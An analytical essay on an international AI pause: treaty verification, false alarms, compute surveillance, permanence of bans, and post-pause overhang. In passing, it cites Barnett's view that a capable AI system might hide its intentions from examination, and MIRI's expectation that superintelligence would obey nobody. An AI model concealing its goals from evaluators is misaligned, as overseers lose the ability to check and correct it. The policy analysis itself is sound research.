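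Some of these precautions are hard to give up. A country that could restart AI development quickly would be better at deterring cheats, but the same readiness would also make it easier for that country to start a breakout itself. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that a freeze fails as soon as one side suspects the other of defecting. It recommends direct lines of communication between the great powers, so they can clear up a misreading before they act on it.

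Coe and Vaynman show why governments refuse the openness that might reduce false alarms. In their model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but if it reveals too much, the monitoring state learns how to attack more effectively and may prefer to do so. The monitored state will anticipate this. When no level of openness satisfies both requirements, the two states can't make a deal. Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in many arms-control talks between the world wars and during the Cold War. Britain, for example, resisted inspections between the wars because they would have exposed its military weaknesses.

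The trade-off is worst when a banned activity shares a site with other secrets, or when inspectors have to look more closely because the activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work. AI has most of these features. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the related problem that governments want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. Real agreements would be harder to sustain than those in the model, because a country that complied could still face punishment after a false alarm.

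The MIRI draft tries to reduce the trade-off. It asks countries to keep AI chips apart from other computers where they can. It also gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and compensates with more automated checks. Scher and colleagues admit that different rules for different sites might look unfair. Such rules might also leave the weakest evidence about military data centres, the sites a rival would worry about most.

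### Would the safeguards in the MIRI draft stop a mistaken attack?

Under the draft, a country accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the accuser isn't satisfied, it can ask for a challenge inspection. Once the Executive Council approves one, the accused country must open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both countries must accept the inspectors, who come from a list prepared in advance and kept by the coalition's technical body. Each country faces at most 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

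Scher and colleagues borrowed the idea of a deadline from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation, but they think even five days may be too long. They hope governments will wait for a ruling before using force, but accept that no agreement can make them wait.

Five days would have been just enough for the Norwegian analysis of Novaya Zemlya to reach the Pentagon, but the American government took eleven weeks to withdraw its suspicion. If response windows last several months, a week of questions does little harm unless the accuser discovers the suspected project when most of the window has passed. An accuser often won't know when a project began, and a frightened government may assume that little time is left.

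If all the sites were in one country, twenty inspections would be enough to check the roughly eleven alarms a year in the first example, but not the 51 that followed when the inspectors lowered their standard. A government that had used up its inspections would have to ignore the remaining alarms or act on them without checking them.

The requirement for consensus is a more serious weakness, because the United States and China, the council's only members at first, could each veto an inspection of itself. Even an innocent government might do so to protect military secrets. The draft also sets no deadline for the council's decision, so an accused member could delay it. The technical body would share everything it learned with both governments, and each would still have its own spies and satellites, but these sources might have raised the false alarm.

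Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes. The AI council would need more members before it could copy that rule. Nobody knows how well the rule would work against a great power, because, as Scher notes, no country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention.

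## Would policing computing power require dangerous surveillance?

Inspectors could avoid some false alarms by watching more closely, but governments could abuse that surveillance. To find every dangerous computation on Earth, inspectors would need to know who owns powerful computers, what those computers are doing and who has the skills to misuse them. They would also need the power to enter buildings and switch machines off. A government could use the same information and powers against journalists, opposition parties or companies that had displeased it. If the system covered the whole world, victims of a tyranny might have no free country to flee to.

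Some people oppose a pause partly because they think the global governance needed to stop AI everywhere would make permanent tyranny unacceptably likely. Supporters mostly answer that they want to monitor only data centres. How long monitoring could stay that limited depends on how much computing power a dangerous project needs.

### The vulnerable world argument

The best-known case for extreme surveillance comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. A nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that one could be made from a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery instead. The few people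 who wanted to destroy cities could then do so, and the threat of prison would not stop them all.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the deaths of 15% of humanity, or the loss of over half of world output for more than a decade. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks that being confident it is false would be unreasonable.

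If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, halting all invention or changing human nature offers little hope, which leaves policing and global governance. In the extreme version of policing, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI scans the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. Bostrom calculated that this would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year.

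Bostrom does not conclude that anyone should build a mass surveillance system. Surveillance could help despots prevent rebellion, and a world government that adopted a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. Narrower measures would be enough for some dangers. For instance, a few closely watched companies could supply made-to-order DNA, so that nobody else needed to own the machines that make it.

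AI development is currently more like the DNA example than the home-made bomb, because it depends on large data centres that inspectors can watch. If better algorithms let a small group build superintelligence on ordinary computers, enforcing a ban might require something close to the panopticon.

### What inspectors would watch under the MIRI draft

Each member country would have 120 days to move its clusters of more than 16 H100s into declared facilities. The government would register the chips' type, location and, where possible, serial numbers, and update the register at least every 90 days. It would also give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction.

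Inspectors would also check what the chips were doing. They could use tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the work owners had declared. A developer seeking approval for a training run would have to let officials examine all its code and data, and could use only methods on an approved list.

Researchers would come under watch too. American and Chinese officials could interview them, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Member states could not assist banned research in any way, including by teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues give rough figures for the number of people who might matter:

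| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Researchers critical to frontier AI | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Several million to tens of millions |

They think it may be feasible to follow a large share of the top researchers. If watching each person took two working days of an official's time a year, the 5,000 company researchers would require about 45 full-time officials, and the conference attendees about 640. Watching ten million people with basic skills would require about 91,000, roughly the full-time staff of East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, in 1989.

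### Is this like controlling nuclear material?

Supporters of a pause point out that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without global totalitarianism, and argue that large data centres are no harder to control. The methods are similar. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras, about 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

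There is even a precedent for restricting ideas. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret by default, even when a private citizen works it out. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, took a gentler approach by helping former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful work. Governments could likewise pay AI researchers to work on something else.

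But an AI agreement would cover many more sites. The estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts are roughly 14 to 43 times the number of declared nuclear facilities, and a 16-chip cluster could fit somewhere much smaller. Inspectors would also be watching equipment with many ordinary uses. Few businesses have a reason to own enriched uranium, but a hospital, film studio or university might own AI chips.

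The most important difference is that the computing power needed for a given AI capability shrinks by two-thirds every year, while the material needed for a nuclear bomb does not. Nuclear inspectors can keep looking for kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, but AI inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters.

### How a 16-chip limit becomes a one-chip limit

If algorithms keep improving at the estimated rate of threefold per year, a limit that starts at 16 chips must fall by two-thirds each year to keep the same capability out of reach. It would be about 5 chips after one year and fewer than 2 after two years.

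| Years after the limit takes effect | Largest unmonitored cluster, in H100s |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 |

After two and a half years, a single chip costing about $30,000 would reach the limit, so officials would have to track every AI chip in the world. After four years, the limit would cover a top gaming graphics card, which is perhaps a fifth as fast as an H100 at this kind of work, so officials would have to monitor computers in people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this, and consider it morally undesirable anyway.

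The dates depend on the rate of progress. If the compute needed fell by only half each year, the limit would take four years to fall from sixteen chips to one. Sixteen chips is also a cautious starting point, and officials might accept some loss of protection before lowering it.

Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the compute threshold at which a policy stops working. They expect watching chips in declared facilities and tracking new chips from the factory to keep working fairly well as the threshold falls. Finding hidden chips becomes impractical much sooner. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

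Clusters are therefore much harder to detect below about 10,000 H100s, which is 625 times the MIRI limit. To find illegal clusters near the MIRI limit, officials would have to rely from the first day on sales records, informants and searches of private premises. Scher and colleagues also expect clusters of under 100 chips to be difficult to find.

### Why planners want to restrict research

If nobody improved the algorithms, the limit could stay at 16 chips. This is one of the main reasons Scher and colleagues would ban some research, although they say such bans are normally a bad idea.

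Scher informally guesses that making frontier AI research illegal would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a 16-chip limit would take about 25 years to fall to one chip. Progress might slow less than that, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas. Gan's rule was that quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research. If the same rule applied to effort, the limit would reach one chip in about eight years.

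Inspectors could not enforce a research ban just by watching large clusters. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models from 2024, took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide. The hardware rules would let anyone repeat such work below the 16-chip limit. Officials would therefore have to watch thousands of researchers, though this would spare millions of computer owners from surveillance. Scher lists possible methods, including monitoring software on work computers, sting operations, review before publication and secure offices where staff can't bring their phones.

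This arrangement works less well if AI can do the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A violator would then need only some chips and a copy of a capable model. To stop people from using legal data centres for banned research, inspectors might have to run automated checks on every request to a model and every answer. AI companies already scan conversations for some forbidden uses, such as making biological weapons. But it would be much harder to prove to a foreign government that the scans caught everything, and the checks would cover ordinary users' private conversations.

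### Could monitoring stay confined to a few buildings?

Most of the monitoring could stay inside declared data centres as long as few chips were hidden elsewhere. Hidden chips also wear out, and nobody could replace them if officials tracked all new ones. If a fifth of them failed each year while algorithms kept improving at the present rate of about threefold a year, the hidden stock could still do 2.4 times as much each year (0.8 × 3). If a research ban cut the rate of progress to a tenth, the stock would instead become about 11% less capable each year. Officials could then gradually relax the search for hidden chips, provided the ban was working.

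Inspectors could check whether data centres follow many of the rules without reading anyone's data. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would let a data centre serve customers but not train a large model. In a "proof-of-training" scheme, a developer saves snapshots of a model during training, and an inspector reruns a few parts of the training to see whether the results match. AI could also review a company's code and tell inspectors only whether the code broke the rules.

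*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building limits into the chips themselves. A chip might stop after a set number of operations, connect only to a fixed group of other chips, or shut down unless its owner kept obtaining new licence codes. The paper acknowledges that such hardware is not ready. Scher and colleagues expect reliable versions to take two to five years to develop, and perhaps another one or two years to fit to existing chips. Until then, inspectors would need regular physical access.

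These methods do more to protect privacy than to limit power. An official who controls the licence codes could shut down a newspaper's AI tools without reading its data. Scher also lists the idea of making chips run only approved models, which would let whoever approves the models decide what AI the public may use. The MIRI draft includes a partial safeguard by giving the Executive Council control of any remote shutdown. Neither the United States nor China could use a shutdown against a domestic critic without the other's agreement. A smaller country on bad terms with both would have less protection.

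### Would unrestrained AI concentrate power more?

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the monitoring, but think racing ahead is the greater threat to freedom. If a company built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. A halt would give governments time to prevent that.

The argument is slightly awkward for MIRI, which expects a superintelligence built with present methods to obey nobody. If MIRI is right, a race is much more likely to end in extinction than in dictatorship, so the danger of an AI-backed dictator adds little to the case for a halt. That danger should matter more to people who think developers could well succeed in controlling superintelligence, but they have less reason to want a long ban.

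A halt would also leave today's AI in use. The Stasi needed people to listen to its recordings and read the letters it opened, which limited how many citizens it could follow closely. AI can now do much of that work cheaply. A government that set up a surveillance system to enforce the ban could therefore use it to follow more people closely than any earlier police state could.

### Lost privacy, abuse at home and permanent tyranny

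Lost privacy, domestic abuse of power and irreversible global tyranny differ greatly in how likely they are and how much harm they would do, but critics of compute monitoring often treat them as one danger.

Some loss of privacy is certain, because the MIRI draft requires it. It would mainly affect data-centre owners and several thousand researchers, unless officials began to check conversations with AI models or search for very small clusters. This is a real drawback of a slowdown, but it is not a catastrophe, so it does not count as an enforcement hazard.

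Some government would likely also abuse this surveillance at home, judging by how governments have used other security powers. In October 1963, US Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved FBI wiretaps on Martin Luther King Jr. because of suspected communist influence on him. The FBI went on to gather details of King's private life, and in 1964 it sent him an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. A Senate committee exposed the campaign in the 1970s, and in 1978 Congress required court approval for intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. The abuse went on for years, but a free press, elections and an independent legislature eventually made reform possible.

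An AI ban would offer similar pretexts. Police who wanted to search an opposition party's offices could claim the party was hiding chips. Scher warns that governments could misuse verification for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The MIRI draft also lets the head of its technical body lower the compute thresholds or widen the research restrictions immediately in an emergency, though the changes lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves them. No country has policed compute in this way, so the only evidence comes from the use of comparable powers. In a dictatorship that already watches its citizens closely, the ban might add little to surveillance beyond better equipment and a more respectable justification.

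Global lock-in is much less likely but would be much worse. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and 25% if only one country is left.

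Caplan attributes the difference to the trouble totalitarian regimes have finding successors who share the founders' zeal. He argued on the economics site Econlib (2005) that a regime with freer rivals must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and that what those leaders see abroad may destroy their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals to learn from. East Germany fits this account, since the Stasi could not save the regime after Hungary opened its border to the West and the Soviet Union declined to send in troops. North Korea is a counterexample. The Kim family has passed power down twice since 1948 despite having a rich democracy next door, though keeping power this way has left the country poor and isolated.

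Caplan's estimates are guesswork, but they give a sense of scale. If enforcing a ban raised the chance of a single world government by four percentage points, and the number of countries would otherwise have stayed the same, his estimates imply that the chance of lasting totalitarianism would rise by about one percentage point. Caplan has warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government, though he added on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost sleep over the prospect.

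The MIRI draft would not create a world government. Countries would keep their own armies and laws, the United States and China could block each other's proposals, and any member could leave with a year's notice. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that a regime could make its rule permanent only if it dominated much of the world and then eliminated outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. Chip inspections alone would achieve none of this. The danger would grow if the United States or China collapsed or submitted to the other, because the remaining power would inherit a working system for monitoring and punishing the rest of the world, run by officials with an interest in keeping the ban after the reasons for it had gone.

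Superintelligence could also make a tyranny permanent by solving the problem of succession. A dictator's heirs may abandon the cause, but an AI that faithfully carried out the dictator's wishes could continue for centuries. A ban would probably prevent more of this danger than it created if inspectors only had to watch large data centres, but this would be much less clear if they had to watch every computer.

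## Could a temporary halt become permanent?

A ban on superintelligence could do lasting harm if governments never lifted it, even if they never abused it. People might go on living much as they do now, with the AI models they already had, while humanity gave up whatever only superintelligence could have achieved.

### Would a permanent halt be an existential catastrophe?

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes three kinds of existential catastrophe: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. A permanent ban doesn't fit neatly into any of them, since life under it might be pleasant. It fits better under one of the definitions that *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) considers, which covers any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future.

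Suppose Earth could support ten billion people at a time for another million years. If each person lived 80 years, that would be 125 trillion lives. If humanity could settle a thousand similar worlds, but only with superintelligence, a permanent ban would prevent 99.9% of the lives that could have existed. On a total view of population ethics, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, this is nearly as bad as extinction.

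Other moral views deny this. Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. People alive today could still lose a great deal if, as Bostrom assumes, superintelligence could raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. On views that give strong priority to preventing suffering, a smaller future may be little loss because it would also contain less suffering.

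There is also a factual dispute about what humanity could achieve without superintelligence. In the discussion beneath *Deconfusing Pauses*, an essay that distinguishes a permanent moratorium from slowing AI, one commenter argues that an endless ban would require either ending scientific progress or constantly surveilling everyone, and that either would be an existential catastrophe. The reply is that governments might need to slow only some kinds of research, and that humanity could still flourish and reach much of the same technology later.

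On the total view, a permanent halt would be far worse than a very long one. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that a delay of more than ten million years could be worth it if it lowered existential risk by a single percentage point. But nobody living under a ban could be sure whether it was permanent. Greaves makes this point about a totalitarian takeover, which might look permanent but turn out to be short-lived.

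### The argument that a pause would outlast its purpose

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who later co-founded a company that aims to automate work, made the best-known case against an indefinite pause in 2023. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose open-ended legal restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments might do this openly, keep extending a measure introduced as temporary, or regulate so strictly that nobody could comply. Barnett compared this last route to American nuclear power, which remained legal but hardly grew after 1990.

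Barnett expects governments to extend a temporary pause by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. A capable system might hide its intentions even under close examination. Barnett doubts that developers could supply proof within decades if the law required it. Governments might also be more afraid to end a long pause, since they would expect AI to advance suddenly afterward.

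Barnett argues that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If that trend continued, a ban that made chips ten times as expensive would lose its effect within about a decade. Any country that defected could also become immensely rich, and governments have failed to close tax havens even though the rewards for defecting there are much smaller. Over centuries, people living under such a police state might come to see technological stagnation as natural.

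Barnett does not find a permanent pause particularly plausible, and the argument contains some reasons to doubt it. If enforcement becomes so hard that only a police state could manage it, governments may well abandon the pause. The argument is stronger as a warning that a halt could last for decades after the reasons for it have gone.

### Why decision-makers might keep postponing

Bostrom describes two ways in which people who want superintelligence eventually might never build it. One is hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future. A swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water may balk at the edge, then balk again a minute later.

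Suppose a government treats a gain or loss t years away as worth 1/(1 + t) of its full value. Launching superintelligence brings 10 points of danger and upheaval at once, and benefits worth 40 points five years later. A launch today is worth 40/6 − 10, or about −3.3, so the government declines. A launch in ten years looks worthwhile, at 40/16 − 10/11, or about +1.6, so the government schedules one. When the date arrives, the launch is again worth −3.3, and the government postpones it for another ten years. A government with a constant annual discount rate would not change its mind merely because the date had come closer.

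The other mechanism works even if everyone is consistent. People in power are seldom very old or very ill, so they may prefer to wait a few decades for safer AI. For example, a group of 45-year-old leaders might decide to wait 20 years. By then they would be 65 and keen to go ahead, but a new group of 45-year-olds would be in charge and would also prefer to wait 20 years.

Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent both kinds of postponement. A company that pauses alone has to resume when a rival catches up, and a country that pauses alone can see others growing richer. The danger is greater if a single dominant power or an international body can decide when the postponement ends. He adds that a pause is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it follows a mass movement against AI, because such a movement may stigmatise the idea of superintelligence.

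American policy on in vitro fertilisation (IVF) shows how a halt can last through neglect, and how competition limits the damage. From 1975, the federal government could fund IVF research only if an ethics board approved it. The board's charter lapsed in 1980 and nobody renewed it, which blocked funding until Congress dropped the requirement in 1993. But British doctors had delivered the first IVF baby in 1978, and private American clinics went ahead without federal money. Tight global enforcement of an AI ban would leave no equivalent of those clinics. It would stop careful developers as well as reckless ones, so nobody could show that careful development works.

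### What happened to earlier moratoria?

Barnett points to several past moratoria, some of which ended quickly while others hardened into lasting bans.

| Activity | How the halt began | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (splicing genes from different organisms) | Scientists voluntarily stopped some experiments in 1974 | They agreed to resume most of them under safety rules in February 1975 |
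| Nuclear tests | The US, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped in late 1958 | The Soviet Union resumed in 1961; a 1963 treaty with no end date banned all but underground tests |
| Human reproductive cloning | Governments reacted to Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997 | Dozens of countries banned it and still do |
| Germany's oldest nuclear reactors | The government shut them for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 | They never reopened, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 |
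| Gain-of-function research (making viruses more infectious or deadly) | The US paused funding for some experiments in 2014 | It lifted the pause in December 2017, then ordered another in May 2025 |
| Germline editing (changing genes that children inherit) | Congress barred American regulators from considering trials in a one-year spending law in 2015 | Congress has repeatedly renewed the ban |

The nuclear case is more complicated than Barnett's summary, which treats the 1963 treaty as the 1958 moratorium written into law. The moratorium had no inspections and collapsed in less than three years. In October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history. The treaty has lasted much longer, partly because other countries could easily detect atmospheric tests and because members could keep developing weapons by testing them underground.

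The German case is also ambiguous. An earlier government had decided in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, so the three-month halt revived an old policy that already had strong support.

Most of these are poor comparisons for an AI ban. A country that forbids human cloning gives up almost no money or military power, and many people find cloning repugnant. Scientists who halted recombinant DNA work wanted to resume it, and the question they had to settle, how to stop dangerous organisms from escaping, was fairly narrow. Enforcement was mostly weak or national. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court later sent him to prison, but no international inspectors had been looking for such work.

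An AI ban would be harder to maintain than the moratoria in the table because more would be at stake, but also harder to escape because enforcement would be stricter. Those moratoria don't show which effect would be stronger, because none combined stakes and enforcement on that scale. But the 1963 treaty suggests that a ban can last when it leaves its members most of what they want. If existing models and specialised AI kept producing useful medicine and software, voters might feel little need for anything more powerful.

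A treaty with a time limit can also become permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Few people regard the extension as a mistake, because the danger the treaty addressed remained. Likewise, a long AI ban would be a mistake only if it continued after the reasons for it were gone.

### On what terms could an AI ban end?

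The MIRI draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- Researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.
- Experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence.
- Governments have strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI.
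- A globally monitored project is ready to develop AI cautiously.

World leaders might add further conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. None of these conditions is binding, and the draft gives no test for whether AI has met them. All members would review the agreement every three years, but any amendment would need the Executive Council's consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the ban in force by itself. Tightening the ban would be easier because the head of the technical body has emergency powers to do so.

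Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, a member may withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, which is standard wording in arms-control treaties. But withdrawal doesn't free it from the ban, because it must first give up its large chip clusters and still faces attack if it pursues superintelligence. There is a good reason for these terms, since one departure could restart the race, but they would also bind a country that had correctly concluded that the ban was no longer necessary.

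Other proposals also require public consent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement called for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, as well as "strong public buy-in". Requiring public support would make a ban more democratic, but it could also prolong the ban if the public remained afraid after scientists were satisfied.

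*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines the problem in most detail. None of the treaties that Finke surveyed, on subjects from warships to the ozone layer, states conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke judges possible conditions mainly by whether they track the real danger, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, and how much freedom they leave governments. These aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify but does not depend on whether AI is safe, while progress in safety research is more relevant but harder to measure. Finke also warns that interested parties would try to manipulate the test. For example, if a ban could end only after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the ban might cause an accident.

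Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could withdraw on four months' notice, about the time the fastest builders have needed to complete a frontier data centre. Finke chose this notice period so that members could stay ahead of an outsider that suddenly acquired enough chips to compete.

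If governments disagree, the ban continues under the MIRI draft, which protects against a premature return to racing but makes a permanent halt more likely. Under Finke's plan, the agreement lapses unless its members choose to keep it, so a single reluctant great power could end it while AI was still dangerous. Finke's plan could still lead to a very long halt if the members agreed on conditions that no developer could meet.

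### Is early collapse more likely?

Many sceptics of a pause worry instead that it would end too soon. The Australian Institute of International Affairs argues that governments increasingly associate AI with survival, influence and military advantage, so rivalry undermines even a limited and conditional slowdown. In Gan's main example, a voluntary agreement between the two leading countries stops working after 18.9 months. Companies that expected large profits from stronger models would also lobby to resume development.

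Treaties that limit valuable weapons have often ended after a country withdrew. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted the size and number of warships, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty expired two years later. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, although that treaty had no end date.

Judging by this record, an AI ban is more likely to collapse early than to last, but it could last a very long time. If a ban has a 20% chance of ending each year, it has an 11% chance of lasting ten years and almost no chance of lasting a century. If governments get used to the ban after ten years and the yearly chance of ending falls to 1%, its chance of lasting a century rises to about 4%. Even a steady 1% chance would eventually end the ban, so for it to be permanent, the yearly chance would have to keep falling towards zero.

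Whether a ban was becoming easier or harder to end would therefore be a better guide to whether it will last than its age. A ban would look more likely to collapse if members exempted military projects, kept teams ready to resume training, or left violations unpunished, or if a country outside the agreement was acquiring enough chips to compete.

A halt would look more likely to become permanent if governments added new conditions whenever researchers met the old ones, or let funding for safety research run out so that nobody was working towards ending the halt. It would also become more likely if members made the agreement harder to leave, for example by installing switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, an option that Scher and colleagues mention but leave out of their draft.

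If governments refused to lift a ban after 30 years, it might be because they had kept raising the standard for lifting it, or because alignment was very difficult. Outsiders could tell which more easily if the governments had written down at the start what evidence would persuade them to let development resume.

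## Would AI advance suddenly once a pause ended?

Lifting a ban could be dangerous even if governments chose the right moment. While the ban lasted, companies might keep buying chips and researchers might keep improving algorithms. Within a few months of its end, developers could put all the accumulated chips and algorithms to use. This unused potential is the overhang that Bostrom lists among the dangers of a pause.

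AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) measures an overhang by how far the leading developers could quickly scale up their training if the law let them. A developer limited to training runs below 10^24 FLOP, but with the chips and skills for a run of 10^27, has a 1,000-fold overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* explains an older usage, which concerns running AI rather than training it. If plenty of chips already exist when someone writes the software for a powerful system, a great many copies of that system could soon be at work. After a pause, developers could both scale up training quickly and run many copies of the resulting model, because the chips that trained it could also run it.

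### Where an overhang comes from

An overhang could have four sources:

- Chips get better. Their computing power per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which is 3.7-fold over five years.
- Companies install more of them. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.
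- Researchers find better algorithms, so the same training run produces a more capable model.
- People find better ways to use models that already exist, such as letting a model reason for longer or check its own work. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) lists an estimate that a single improvement made after a model's main training is usually worth 5 to 30 times more training compute.

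Developers could adopt better ways of using existing models as soon as they found them, so most of the progress from these methods would come during the pause. But the chips and algorithms needed for very large training runs would go unused until governments raised the limit.

### The arithmetic of a five-year pause

Suppose governments stop frontier training for five years but restrict nothing else. If installed compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumed, it grows about 1,000-fold (2^10 = 1,024), counting both better chips and more of them. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, each operation in a training run accomplishes about 240 times as much by the end (3^5 = 243). "Effective compute", which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, would then be about 250,000 times larger.

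Tom Davidson guessed in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would require about 10,000 times more effective compute than AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks.

The figure of 250,000 is an upper bound for those growth rates. It would be reached only if chip makers sold as much as they would have without the pause, researchers progressed just as fast without being able to test ideas in large runs, and developers could use all the new compute at once.

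Even paying for the chips would be difficult. If computing power per dollar rises only 3.7-fold, a thousandfold increase in compute would cost about 275 times as much. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. At 275 times that rate, Anthropic would spend about $11 trillion a year, equal to roughly a third of American GDP.

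The overhang shrinks quickly under slower growth or a broader halt:

| What happens during the five years | Growth in compute | Gain from algorithms | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only large training runs stop | 1,024 | 243 | 249,000 |
| Only large training runs stop, and compute doubles every nine months | 102 | 243 | 25,000 |
| Research also slows to a tenth of its pace | 1,024 | 1.7 | 1,800 |
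| Chip production also stops, but research continues | 1 | 243 | 243 |
| Chip production stops and research slows to a tenth | 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The second row uses Epoch AI's slower growth rate. The rows without chip production ignore worn-out chips, which would reduce the total further.

An overhang could let developers advance faster after a pause, but even the largest figure would not take AI beyond where it would have been without one. The compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. With algorithms improving threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so uninterrupted development would increase it by a factor of 250,000 in about 4.6 years.

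### Why a fast jump could be worse than steady progress

If developers used up the whole overhang in one year, each tenfold increase in effective compute would take just over two months, compared with about ten months in ordinary development, at 15-fold growth a year. Safety researchers would have that much less time to find and fix one model's problems before the next model arrived. Employers, courts and the people who defend computer networks would also have less time to adapt.

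The gap between rivals would widen too. In ordinary development, a company three months ahead of its competitor has about twice as much effective compute. During the one-year jump, the same lead would give it 22 times as much. A country that fell slightly behind could have good reason to fear a decisive defeat, and that fear makes preventive strikes tempting.

How much a sudden jump after a pause would matter depends on which models safety researchers need to study. A five-year pause followed by a one-year jump gives them six years in total, more than the 4.6 they would have had without a pause, but they would have increasingly powerful models to study in only one of those years. If they learn most of what they need from studying systems close to the dangerous ones, they could end up worse off. MIRI's supporters expect those systems to be too dangerous to learn from safely, so they would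 much prefer the five years of pause.

### The case for taking overhang seriously

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that if a pause did not cover hardware research, better chips alone would make AI at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately train more powerful models more cheaply. The campaign group PauseAI quotes this argument in *Pausing AI development might go wrong* and calls it a serious concern. Belrose's figures are much lower than 250,000 because they leave out growth in the number of chips and improvements in algorithms.

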